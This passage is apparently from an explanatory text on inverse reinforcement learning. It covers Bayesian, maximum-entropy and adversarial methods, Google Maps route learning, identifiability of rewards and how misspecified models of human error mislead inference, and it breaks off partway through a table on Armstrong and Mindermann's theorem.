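All of these methods return a single set of weights or a single policy, with no indication of how sure the program should be. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability for every candidate reward function instead. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

where P(R) is what the observer believed beforehand. The remaining term needs a behavioural model that allows for mistakes, and the standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational one:

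P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the perfect chooser that Ng and Russell assume.

Suppose Alice chooses between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, both ready on the counter, and β is 2. Under one hypothesis coffee is worth 1 more to her than tea, and under the other it is worth 1 less. She takes the coffee with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. Each coffee she takes multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e², about 7.4. If the odds start even, after three mornings of coffee they are e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

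If she has tea on the fourth morning, the odds fall to about 55 to 1, so the program becomes less sure without discarding its hypothesis. A short record can show the direction of a preference long before it shows the strength. The same three coffees are much weaker evidence against a third possibility, that she doesn't care which she gets. Indifference gives coffee a probability of 0.5 each morning, so the odds in favour of a preference are only about 5.5 to 1.

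This approach takes a lot of computation. A real problem has far too many reward functions for a program to score them all, so Ramachandran and Amir's method samples them, visiting the probable ones more often. For each one it visits, the program has to solve the forward problem again to find Q. The result also depends on the Boltzmann formula accurately describing how Alice errs, and a later section covers what happens when it doesn't.

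### Whole routes instead of single turns

A model can satisfy Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and still be useless for predicting what someone will do. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip circling the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges.

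The same group's solution, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) present in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose the most evenly spread probabilities that still match the totals. Entropy measures this evenness, and maximising it means that the model favours no route more than the features require. When actions have certain results, the answer has a simple form:

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

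Here f lists the route's feature totals, θ the weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible routes. Equally good routes are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. To find θ, the program compares the drivers' feature totals with the model's expected totals. If the drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on interstates. It stops when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

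The formula looks like the Boltzmann one, but it applies to entire routes rather than single actions, so the predictions can differ. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads directly to B and the other later forks into two. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational at each junction takes the direct road half the time and each branch of the fork a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, each route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the junction model's result as a defect, because it can make the best route less probable than a worse one with fewer junctions. It isn't obviously a defect in a model of human psychology, since people may well decide one junction at a time.

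Ziebart's group tested the models on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 22 features described the type of road, its speed, its lanes and the turns. Speed alone seemed unlikely to explain the drivers' choices. An earlier study of 102 drivers found that only 35 per cent of their 2,517 routes were the fastest available, according to a popular route planner. In the group's own small survey of 21 students, no more than 2 preferred the route Google Maps suggested for a familiar trip, under any conditions.

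The researchers trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and destination and compared its most likely route with the one the cab took. The maximum-entropy model's routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4 per cent for a planner based on travel time, 75.3 per cent for a margin method and 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model. The maximum-entropy model also assigned a typical real trip nearly three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did. It chose routes substantially better than the travel-time planner, but only slightly better than the junction-by-junction model.

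A model of this kind can also infer where someone is going from the first half of a trip. It compares how sensible the route so far would be for each possible destination, so if a cab is heading west, the model gives the eastern suburbs a low probability.

Road networks suit the 2008 formula because a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the left-hand road. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula overrates gambles, since a rare lucky result with a high reward gets exponential weight. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, allows the person to respond to chance events only after they happen. It keeps Bellman's recursion but replaces the value of the best action with a softer combination of all of them:

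V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), with P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Rust's economic model from the 1980s gives the same probabilities if the influences the observer can't see follow a particular distribution. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### A judge and an imitator

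The methods so far mostly need a known set of transition probabilities and a list of features. Neither exists for, say, a simulated robot with many joints. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to act like the demonstrator. The other is a judge, called the discriminator, which looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the demonstrator. The judge adjusts itself to maximise

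E[ log D(s, a) ] over the demonstrator's actions + E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] over the policy's actions

and the policy adjusts itself to make the same sum small. The policy needs to practise in the environment or a simulator, but nobody has to write down how that environment works.

The judge's score serves as a reward during training, but it is a poor record of what the demonstrator wants. If the imitation becomes perfect, the judge can do no better than answer one half everywhere, and its score no longer favours any action over another. Justin Fu and colleagues changed this in 2018 by giving the judge a fixed form:

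D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

When D is one half, f equals the logarithm of the policy's probability, so f still contains information about which actions are better. Fu and colleagues then split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a correction for what the state leads to later. They carried only the state reward over to the four-legged robot with two disabled legs.

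*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) notes that training two networks against each other can be unstable. Route-finding poses a more basic obstacle, because a policy has to be different for every destination, while the reward for each stretch of road can stay the same. On a map with 200 million states, a table of policies for every destination would need 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards.

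### Two hundred million states

Google's researchers used that map. Their 110 million demonstrations were trips that people had made over two weeks with navigation switched on. Names were removed, as were loops, very long trips and bad GPS traces. Before training on the whole world, the researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Syracuse and Kolkata. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly.

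Their own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), treats the traveller as weighing all possible routes for the first H steps and simply following the best one after that. With H at zero it reduces to a margin method, with H at 1 to the Bayesian model's junction-by-junction choice, and with no limit on H to maximum entropy. The reward function came in several sizes. The smallest was a weighted sum of road features. Another had a separate adjustable number for every road segment, and the largest added a neural network to that. These are the percentages of car trips matched exactly in the nine areas:

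| Method | Weighted sum | One number per segment | Segments plus neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Travel time with hand-tuned penalties, for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.7 per cent, so the simplest margin method did no better than hand-tuning. The choice among the three probabilistic methods hardly affects accuracy. RHIP leads maximum entropy by about a quarter of a percentage point, a difference the researchers call significant at a looser threshold than usual. A richer reward function adds about five points with any of the three. RHIP's practical advantage is speed, since it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy with H at 10.

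The worldwide model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster, and raised exact matches for driving from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The 16 per cent improvement that the researchers report is relative to the old figure. About half of driving trips still differ from the suggested route somewhere. Because the travellers had navigation on, some were presumably following the app's existing advice, which if anything should have favoured the older system.

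Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the company limits the computation such a large model needs by calculating the reward of every road segment once, storing the results, and running an ordinary shortest-path search for each request. He also describes a street in Nottingham that the map listed as private because it had a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers went through it all the time, so the program learned to give that stretch a large positive reward. This improved the suggested routes, but the reward corrects an error in the map rather than reflecting what drivers enjoy. A model with 360 million adjustable rewards can use them to store anything that helps predict behaviour, including corrections for the analyst's mistakes about the world. The researchers warn that some of what it learns will not be what travellers really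 prefer.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still draw on the early methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) restates Ng and Russell's programme from 2000 for modern optimisation software. Dong's account from September 2026 gives the margin method with penalties as its standard formulation. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, starts from the margin and maximum-entropy approaches. These papers don't show how common each method is, and Gleave and Toyer's judgement about causal entropy is now four years old.

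The most widely used relative of these methods is probably the reward model that companies train when they tune a chatbot on human feedback. People choose between two answers, and the program fits a reward to each so that the Boltzmann formula predicts their choice. The calculation is the same as for Alice's coffee and tea, with answers in place of drinks and a neural network in place of the two hypotheses.

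## Can behaviour alone settle what a person values?

Ng and Russell's program could give Alice's bedroom a reward of either −1 or 0, because her behaviour fits both equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. The same problem arose with the actor rule, under which the coffee goes to whoever acts, and the Alice rule, under which it always goes to Alice.

Suppose the observer knows exactly how the kitchen works, has the right behavioural model, and has watched Alice for so long that he knows how often she takes each action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what he still can't know under the behavioural models that most IRL methods use.

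### Different rewards, same behaviour

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Two reward functions can differ in any of these ways and still make the same behaviour optimal:

- **Zero reward:** R(s, a, s′) = 0. If Alice cares about nothing, every action is as good as any other, so whatever she does is optimal.
- **Positive scaling:** R′ = cR, with c > 0. Counting her rewards in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which action is best.
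- **Potential shaping:** R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any number attached to each state. She receives an advance when she enters a state and repays it with interest when she leaves.
- **Redistribution:** Σ p(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′). Reward moves between the possible results of an action, but the average stays the same.

Shaping can change when a reward arrives without changing behaviour. Suppose Alice can walk straight to the office or stop at a café on the way, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If we add 90 to her reward for arriving at the café and subtract 100 from her reward for leaving it, the two changes cancel, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9 × 100, or 90. She will take the same route whether she loves arriving and hates leaving or is indifferent to both. Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, proved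 in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are.

Behaviour may not show which outcome a person prefers, because different values for the outcomes can give an action the same average value. Suppose a woman's coffee machine works on 95 mornings in 100 and jams on the other 5. If coffee is worth 5 to her and a jam is worth 0, running the machine is worth 0.95 × 5, or 4.75, on average. If coffee is worth 4 and a jam is worth 19, the average is 3.8 + 0.95, which is also 4.75. An observer who sees only that she runs the machine can't tell whether she prefers coffee or a jam.

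### Why mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Suppose coffee, tea and water are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Alice, and all three are ready on the counter. If she always picks the best option, she has coffee every day, and the observer learns nothing about how she compares tea with water. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, she has coffee on about 71 mornings in 100, tea on 26, and water on 3 or 4. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives

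ln( P(a | s) / P(b | s) ) = β [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ]

The observer can now calculate that the person values coffee more than tea by ln(71/26), or about 1, and tea more than water by about 2. This works because, under this model, the person makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If the person never made mistakes, their choices would not show the size of these differences.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution, and that the same is true of maximum-causal-entropy policies. Under either model, behaviour can therefore show whether a person cares about anything and how large their rewards are. A Boltzmann-rational person who cared about nothing would take every action equally often, while doubling the rewards of someone who did care would lead them to make fewer mistakes.

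Optimal behaviour fits a much wider range of rewards. The observer can change the rewards in any way that keeps the best actions the best, so he could raise or lower the value of water almost at will. The range is wider still if Alice doesn't show him all her best actions. If she values coffee and tea equally but happens to take coffee every day, he can't tell the tie from a preference for coffee.

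Counting the unknowns shows why even noisy behaviour doesn't settle everything. Cao and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the state and the action. With n states and k actions, the observer needs n × k numbers. The probabilities of her actions in each state have to add up to 1, so her policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves one number per state missing, and Cao and colleagues show that the missing number is the value of being there. The observer can pick any values V(s) he likes, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and her policy. With the maximum-causal-entropy formula from the previous section, it is

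r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A person's choices show how much she values each action compared with the others, counting everything that follows from it, but not how much of that value is immediate and how much comes later.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

For many purposes, the observer doesn't need the missing reward values. Redistribution doesn't change the average reward of any action. Shaping changes a policy's total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so all policies shift by the same amount. Skalse and Abate conclude that an observer using either noisy model can recover the complete ranking of policies in the environment where he watched the person act.

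That ranking is enough for a robot to do the best thing for her there, and it also helps when the robot can't do the best thing. Suppose a robot can carry cups but can't work the coffee machine. It has to learn whether she prefers tea or water, which it could do from a month of noisy choices but not from a month of perfect ones.

An apprentice that does the same task as the demonstrator in the same surroundings needs even less, because copying her policy is enough. Google's large reward for the gated street in Nottingham is also harmless as long as the gate stays open.

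Some ambiguity may not be about a person's values. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. They show that reward functions that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard such functions as the same incentives in different units and call the choice between them representational.

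### A toll on the stairs

Units matter once someone adds a penalty of known size. In the previous section, Alice went from the bedroom to the kitchen and stayed there. Let γ be 0.9, and compare two reward functions that both make this optimal. The first gives 0 per step in the bedroom and 1 in the kitchen, while the second gives 0.9 and 1. Multiplying the first by 0.1 and adding 0.9 gives the second, so they are equivalent by Amin and Singh's definition.

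Now suppose that changing rooms costs her 2, because the stairs are being repaired. A reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the comparison for someone in the bedroom is:

| Rewards (bedroom, kitchen) | Go to the kitchen | Stay in the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

With the first function she still goes to the kitchen, and with the second she stays in bed. Her earlier behaviour, if it was optimal, gives the observer no way to predict which she will do. A robot deciding whether to carry her over the rubble has the same problem.

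Noisy behaviour would have helped the observer tell the two functions apart. Before the repairs, going to the kitchen at once beats waiting one more step by 0.9 under the first function and by 0.09 under the second. If β is 2, she goes at once 86 per cent of the time under the first and 54 per cent under the second. But she would also go at once 54 per cent of the time under the first function if β were 0.2. Unless the observer knows β, which measures how carefully she chooses, he can't tell a weak preference from a strong one that she acts on carelessly.

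### A small change of surroundings

Knowing β fixes the units, but it doesn't rule out shaping or redistribution, and both can cause problems when the environment changes. If tea is worth a guaranteed 2 to Alice and the coffee machine wears out until it works only one morning in ten, the two explanations of why she runs it predict different choices. Under the first, running the machine is worth 0.5, so she switches to tea. Under the second, it is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 19, or 17.5, so she keeps running it.

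A small change can be enough. Coffee could be worth 105 to her and a jam −1,900, which also averages 4.75 when the machine works 95 times in 100. If the machine's reliability falls by one percentage point, running it is worth −15.3 on average.

Changing the discount factor has the same effect on shaping. In the café example, the bonus for arriving and the penalty for leaving cancelled because γ was 0.9. If a robot plans on her behalf with γ at 0.89, the penalty of 100 counts for only 89 against the bonus of 90, so the café gains 1. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, it would gain 100. The observer can make the café look as good or as bad as he likes without contradicting anything she did.

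To measure how bad this can get, Skalse and Abate need a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't work, because a reward function and a thousand times the same function would be far apart even though they rank all policies identically. A tiny reward function and its negative would be close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measures, called STARC metrics, remove shaping and redistribution, then rescale what is left to a standard size before comparing. In the version they mostly use, a distance of 0 means two reward functions rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other can't lose much reward, and a large distance means it can.

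They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum, or arbitrarily close to it. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, and for any policy the observer might have seen. It also holds if the discount factor changes, provided the person's actions affect where they end up. Whatever Alice wants, at least one function in each pair is about 0.5 or more away from it.

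Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid, where steering right moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each outcome, while another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1. If the grid stops being slippery and the robot goes exactly where it steers, the first function rewards it for steering right and the second penalises it.

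This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that a sensible program would choose the wrong function. People would reject the idea that Alice values a jammed coffee machine at 19 because of what they already know about coffee drinkers, and that knowledge doesn't come from her behaviour. A program can have it too, as a preference for simple reward functions or a rule that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which rewards that don't depend on the action can be recovered from a single environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the true reward is probably simple, a program that looks for simple rewards may well come close to it, though its predictions are then only as good as that assumption.

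### Watching her somewhere else

The worn-out machine can also work in the observer's favour. If he watches Alice both before and after it wears out, he has two averages instead of one. With tea as the fixed point of comparison at 2, and c and j as the values of coffee and a jam, a noisy chooser's behaviour tells him that

0.95c + 0.05j = 4.75

0.10c + 0.90j = 0.5

Only c = 5 and j = 0 satisfy both equations, so he can rule out a love of jams. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward function produces a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the observer can recover that function up to a constant. The constant is reward she gets whatever she does, so it doesn't affect her choices.

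The "sufficiently different" condition matters in practice. If the machine's reliability had fallen only from 95 to 94 per cent, the two equations would be nearly the same, and an error of 0.05 in one of the averages would shift the estimated gap between coffee and a jam by 5. The observer would need to watch a very large number of breakfasts to estimate the averages precisely enough.

Changing a person's discount factor is also harder than giving them a second coffee machine. People can't usually make themselves less patient when asked, so the observer may have to compare two people and assume that they want the same things. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two demonstrators who differ only in their discount factors reveal the reward up to a constant only if the environment meets a further condition. For example,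 if nothing they do affects where they end up, patience has no bearing on their choices, so the second demonstrator behaves exactly like the first and the observer learns nothing new.

An observer who can choose the environments can infer more from behaviour. Amin and Singh give the examples of a psychologist who can rebuild a mouse's maze and an engineer who can ask a driver to try different terrain. They distinguish the harmless representational ambiguity from experimental ambiguity, which remains only because the observer hasn't yet run the right experiment. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

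Amin and Singh assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally. An observer can then never rule out a reward of zero from behaviour alone, because any behaviour, including that of a hungry mouse, is optimal for a mouse that cares about nothing. They do not require their method to get that case right.

### Tasks with a price attached

The toll on the stairs can also be used to measure what a person values. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides what a person wants into two parts. The robot knows the goal of the task at hand, but not what the person wants in every task, such as staying healthy or not breaking the law. For instance, a car may know that it should park in a certain space, but not that boxing in the neighbours is rude.

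If the robot can choose the tasks, it can change the rewards by known amounts and see what the person does. Suppose Alice can stay in a room for ever or leave for a reference room worth 0, and the first room's unknown value is between −1 and 1. The robot adds a known reward or penalty for staying. Alice stays only if the room's value plus the added amount is at least 0, and leaves only if that total is at most 0. If the robot picks each amount to halve the remaining range, ten tasks narrow it from 2 to about 0.002. The robot can test many rooms in the same task, so a bigger house doesn't take more tasks. Because the added rewards are in known units, this method also recovers the scale of Alice's rewards, leaving only a constant added to all of them undetermined.

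A robot usually can't design the environments in which it watches people act. When it has to take tasks as they come, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee that it will ever identify the reward. If every day brings the same task, the robot learns nothing after the first demonstration, though it also needs nothing more to do that task well. Instead, they limit the number of times the person has to correct the robot. The robot proposes a plan for each task, and if the plan is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows it what to do.

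Their robot keeps a region of candidate reward functions, plans with the one at the centre, and cuts away half the region after each surprise. With d unknown weights, it makes at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065. The formula is cautious, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d. The person has to inspect every plan and notice when one is bad, which is reasonable for parking and much less so for a plan that she can't follow.

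Letting the person teach doesn't by itself remove the problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues takes place in a single environment, so several reward functions may still fit the person's behaviour when the game ends.

### What a room reveals about the person who lives there

All these remedies require observing more behaviour, but a person's surroundings may already contain some of the evidence. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot sees Alice's room on the day it arrives, with an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, but never sees Alice do anything.

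Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one in three crossings of the room. After ten crossings, the chance of it still standing would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. If Alice takes care to walk round it, the chance is close to 100 per cent. Finding the vase intact therefore makes the odds that she cares about it nearly 60 times higher. A carpet provides no such evidence, because it looks much the same whether or not she minds walking on it. Shah and colleagues' program makes this kind of calculation with the maximum-causal-entropy model, adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's current state.

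They tested it in small simulated rooms, where they gave the robot an incomplete instruction such as "go to the purple door". The robot combined the instruction with the preferences it had inferred, and walked round the vase. In a second room, a toy train ran along a track. A robot penalised for changing anything immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train intact and didn't care where on the track it was. In a third test, the robot had no instruction, but there were two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and went to pick more.

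The same ambiguity appears in a test with batteries. Alice started with two batteries and has one left, and the train is running. The robot concludes both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. The inferred dislike makes no difference in this test, because putting the last battery into the train satisfies both preferences. In another house, a robot acting on that dislike might throw the batteries away.

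When the robot knows where Alice started, the program fails if the vase stands far from any route she would sensibly take. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot infers almost nothing and breaks it on the way to its own destination. If the robot doesn't know where she started, it also considers pasts in which she would have passed the vase, so the intact vase is again evidence that she cares about it.

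The robot also has to assume how long she has been there. In the battery test, if it assumes 100 steps, it must suppose she waited until the 98th to put a battery in the train, which hardly fits any reward function. Shah and colleagues found that when the assumed time is wrong, the robot does about as well as it would by following the instruction alone. They also gave the program the transition probabilities and a list of relevant features, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. Without the transition probabilities, the robot couldn't tell whether Alice had put the apples in the basket or they had fallen in.

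## What happens when the person makes mistakes?

Alice prefers tea to coffee, but the tea has run out and she keeps forgetting to buy more, so every morning she makes coffee. A robot watching her believes there is still tea in the tin. With the same two hypotheses and β as in the earlier coffee-and-tea example, its odds that she prefers coffee rise from even to about 22,000 to 1 after five mornings. The robot is now almost certain of something false, and watching longer will make it more certain.

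A robot that knew the tin was empty would have been right to infer nothing about how Alice compares the two drinks. The first robot calculated correctly, but its model of her behaviour didn't match how she came to act, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. Even with the right model, an observer may be unable to tell the true reward function from several others, but with the wrong model it may rule out the true one.

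### Options she never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a robot's mistakes about what a person could have done. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because he notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

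To find out how much such mistakes matter, the researchers simulated a person crossing four grids that contained lava. The person took the best available route, and a robot inferred from that one route how much the person minded lava and long travel times. They then compared a robot that knew which routes had been available with one that didn't. Regret is how much less reward the misinformed robot earned, and negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. "Best option" means the best in either the person's real set of options or the robot's assumed one.

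| Could the person take the best option? | Robot's assumed set of options | Effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | Usually too sure | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | Usually not sure enough | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | Usually too sure | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | Usually not sure enough | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some added | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

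The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. Alice's empty tin belongs in the fourth row, where the robot usually ended up less sure than it should have been. This kind of mistake therefore doesn't typically make the robot increasingly confident in something false. That happens in the kitchen partly because the same missing option skews the evidence in the same direction every morning, whereas each simulated person gave only one demonstration.

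The last row is by far the worst. Suppose Alice can choose only instant coffee or nothing, but the robot thinks she is choosing between instant coffee, fresh coffee and tea. She takes the instant coffee, which is the worst drink on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that she likes bad drinks. In one of the grids, a person who disliked both lava and long walks had only two poor routes and took the slightly better one. The robot believed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it inferred that the person wanted both lava and long walks.

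Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming too many options, since a larger set is less likely to leave out an option the person had. That advice would not have helped with the tea, because the robot's mistake was to include an option that didn't exist. Their other suggestion, that the robot should check its list of options with the person, would have prevented that mistake. They also point out that they mostly drew the sets of options at random, which is not how people overlook things.

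### A walk past the doughnut shop

People also make mistakes about options they know they have. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

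Under this rule, people can change their minds as time passes. If k is 1 and a step is a day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to her today. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth about 3.4) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth about 3.2). When the thirtieth day arrives, she takes the 100 dollars. The usual discount factor γ never produces such a reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

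The program observes simulated people walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. The options are a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose Alice values the café at 10 and a doughnut at 4, and k is 1. She is two steps from one doughnut shop and five steps from the café, and the shortest path to the café passes the other doughnut shop after three steps.

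At the start, the café is worth 10/6 to her, or about 1.7, and the nearer doughnut shop 4/3, or about 1.3, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth its full 4, and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in and has a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call a person like this Naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated, meaning she does foresee it. She takes a six-step detour to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. At the start, the café by this route is worth 10/7 to her, or about 1.4.

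A fixed preference can't explain Alice's route. If she had wanted a doughnut most, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café most, she would have kept walking. An observer who allows only for random noise has to attribute her route to carelessness, but one who knows about temptation can use it to estimate how much she values the café. If doughnuts are worth 4 and k is 1, the café must be worth more than 8 for her to have set off for it, and less than 12 for her to have stopped for a doughnut.

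The program isn't given k. It compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probable ones, of which there are usually several. For example, if Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes after seeing the walker choose the café twice. They found temptation the most plausible reason for Alice's route and avoiding temptation the most plausible for Beth's. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a false belief or a simple liking for one shop more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations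 higher.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. Fifty-four per cent judged that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59 per cent. The human figure has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split, but it is still hard to reconcile with the rule that a person likes best whatever she chooses most often. Because the walkers were drawings, the experiments could test only whether the program agreed with people, and both could have been wrong.

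### Good predictions for bad reasons

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Steinhardt and Evans describe other ways a wrong model can mislead. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to enjoy walks, and someone who keeps forgetting their password may appear to enjoy resetting it. A pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may not be expressing any value at all, and a program that infers his values from a video has to classify the blow as an action or not.

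They also simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1, and the observer has to infer how much finishing is worth to her. Someone who planned perfectly would either do the task on the first day, since finishing early is slightly better, or never do it. After six days of waiting, a program that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the ninth day, the program attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

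Checking how well each model predicts what people do can miss such errors and favor the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days, while one that includes her goal but gets the details of her plan slightly wrong might be right on only 97. The first program's mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and she takes it.

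Even predictions about new situations may not be enough to show what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted without valuing it both predict his behaviour well in almost any circumstances. People choose between these theories using what they know about addiction, and predicting his smoking more accurately would not help them.

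### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a theorem. They use the word "planner" for whatever converts a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The argument starts as follows:

1. Let π be Alice's policy. It specifies what she does in every possible situation, and the observer knows all of it.
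2. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). Alice's real planner and real reward function together return π.
3. The observer sees only π, so any pair of planner and reward function for which p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly.
4. For any reward function at all, some planner makes a fitting pair. One that always works is the planner that ignores the reward function and returns π.

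The observer therefore can't rule out a single reward function. These are some of the pairs that fit Alice's behaviour in the kitchen:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink in the house, but forgets to go shopping | Tea 3, coffee 2, nothing 0 | She prefers tea and is forgetful |
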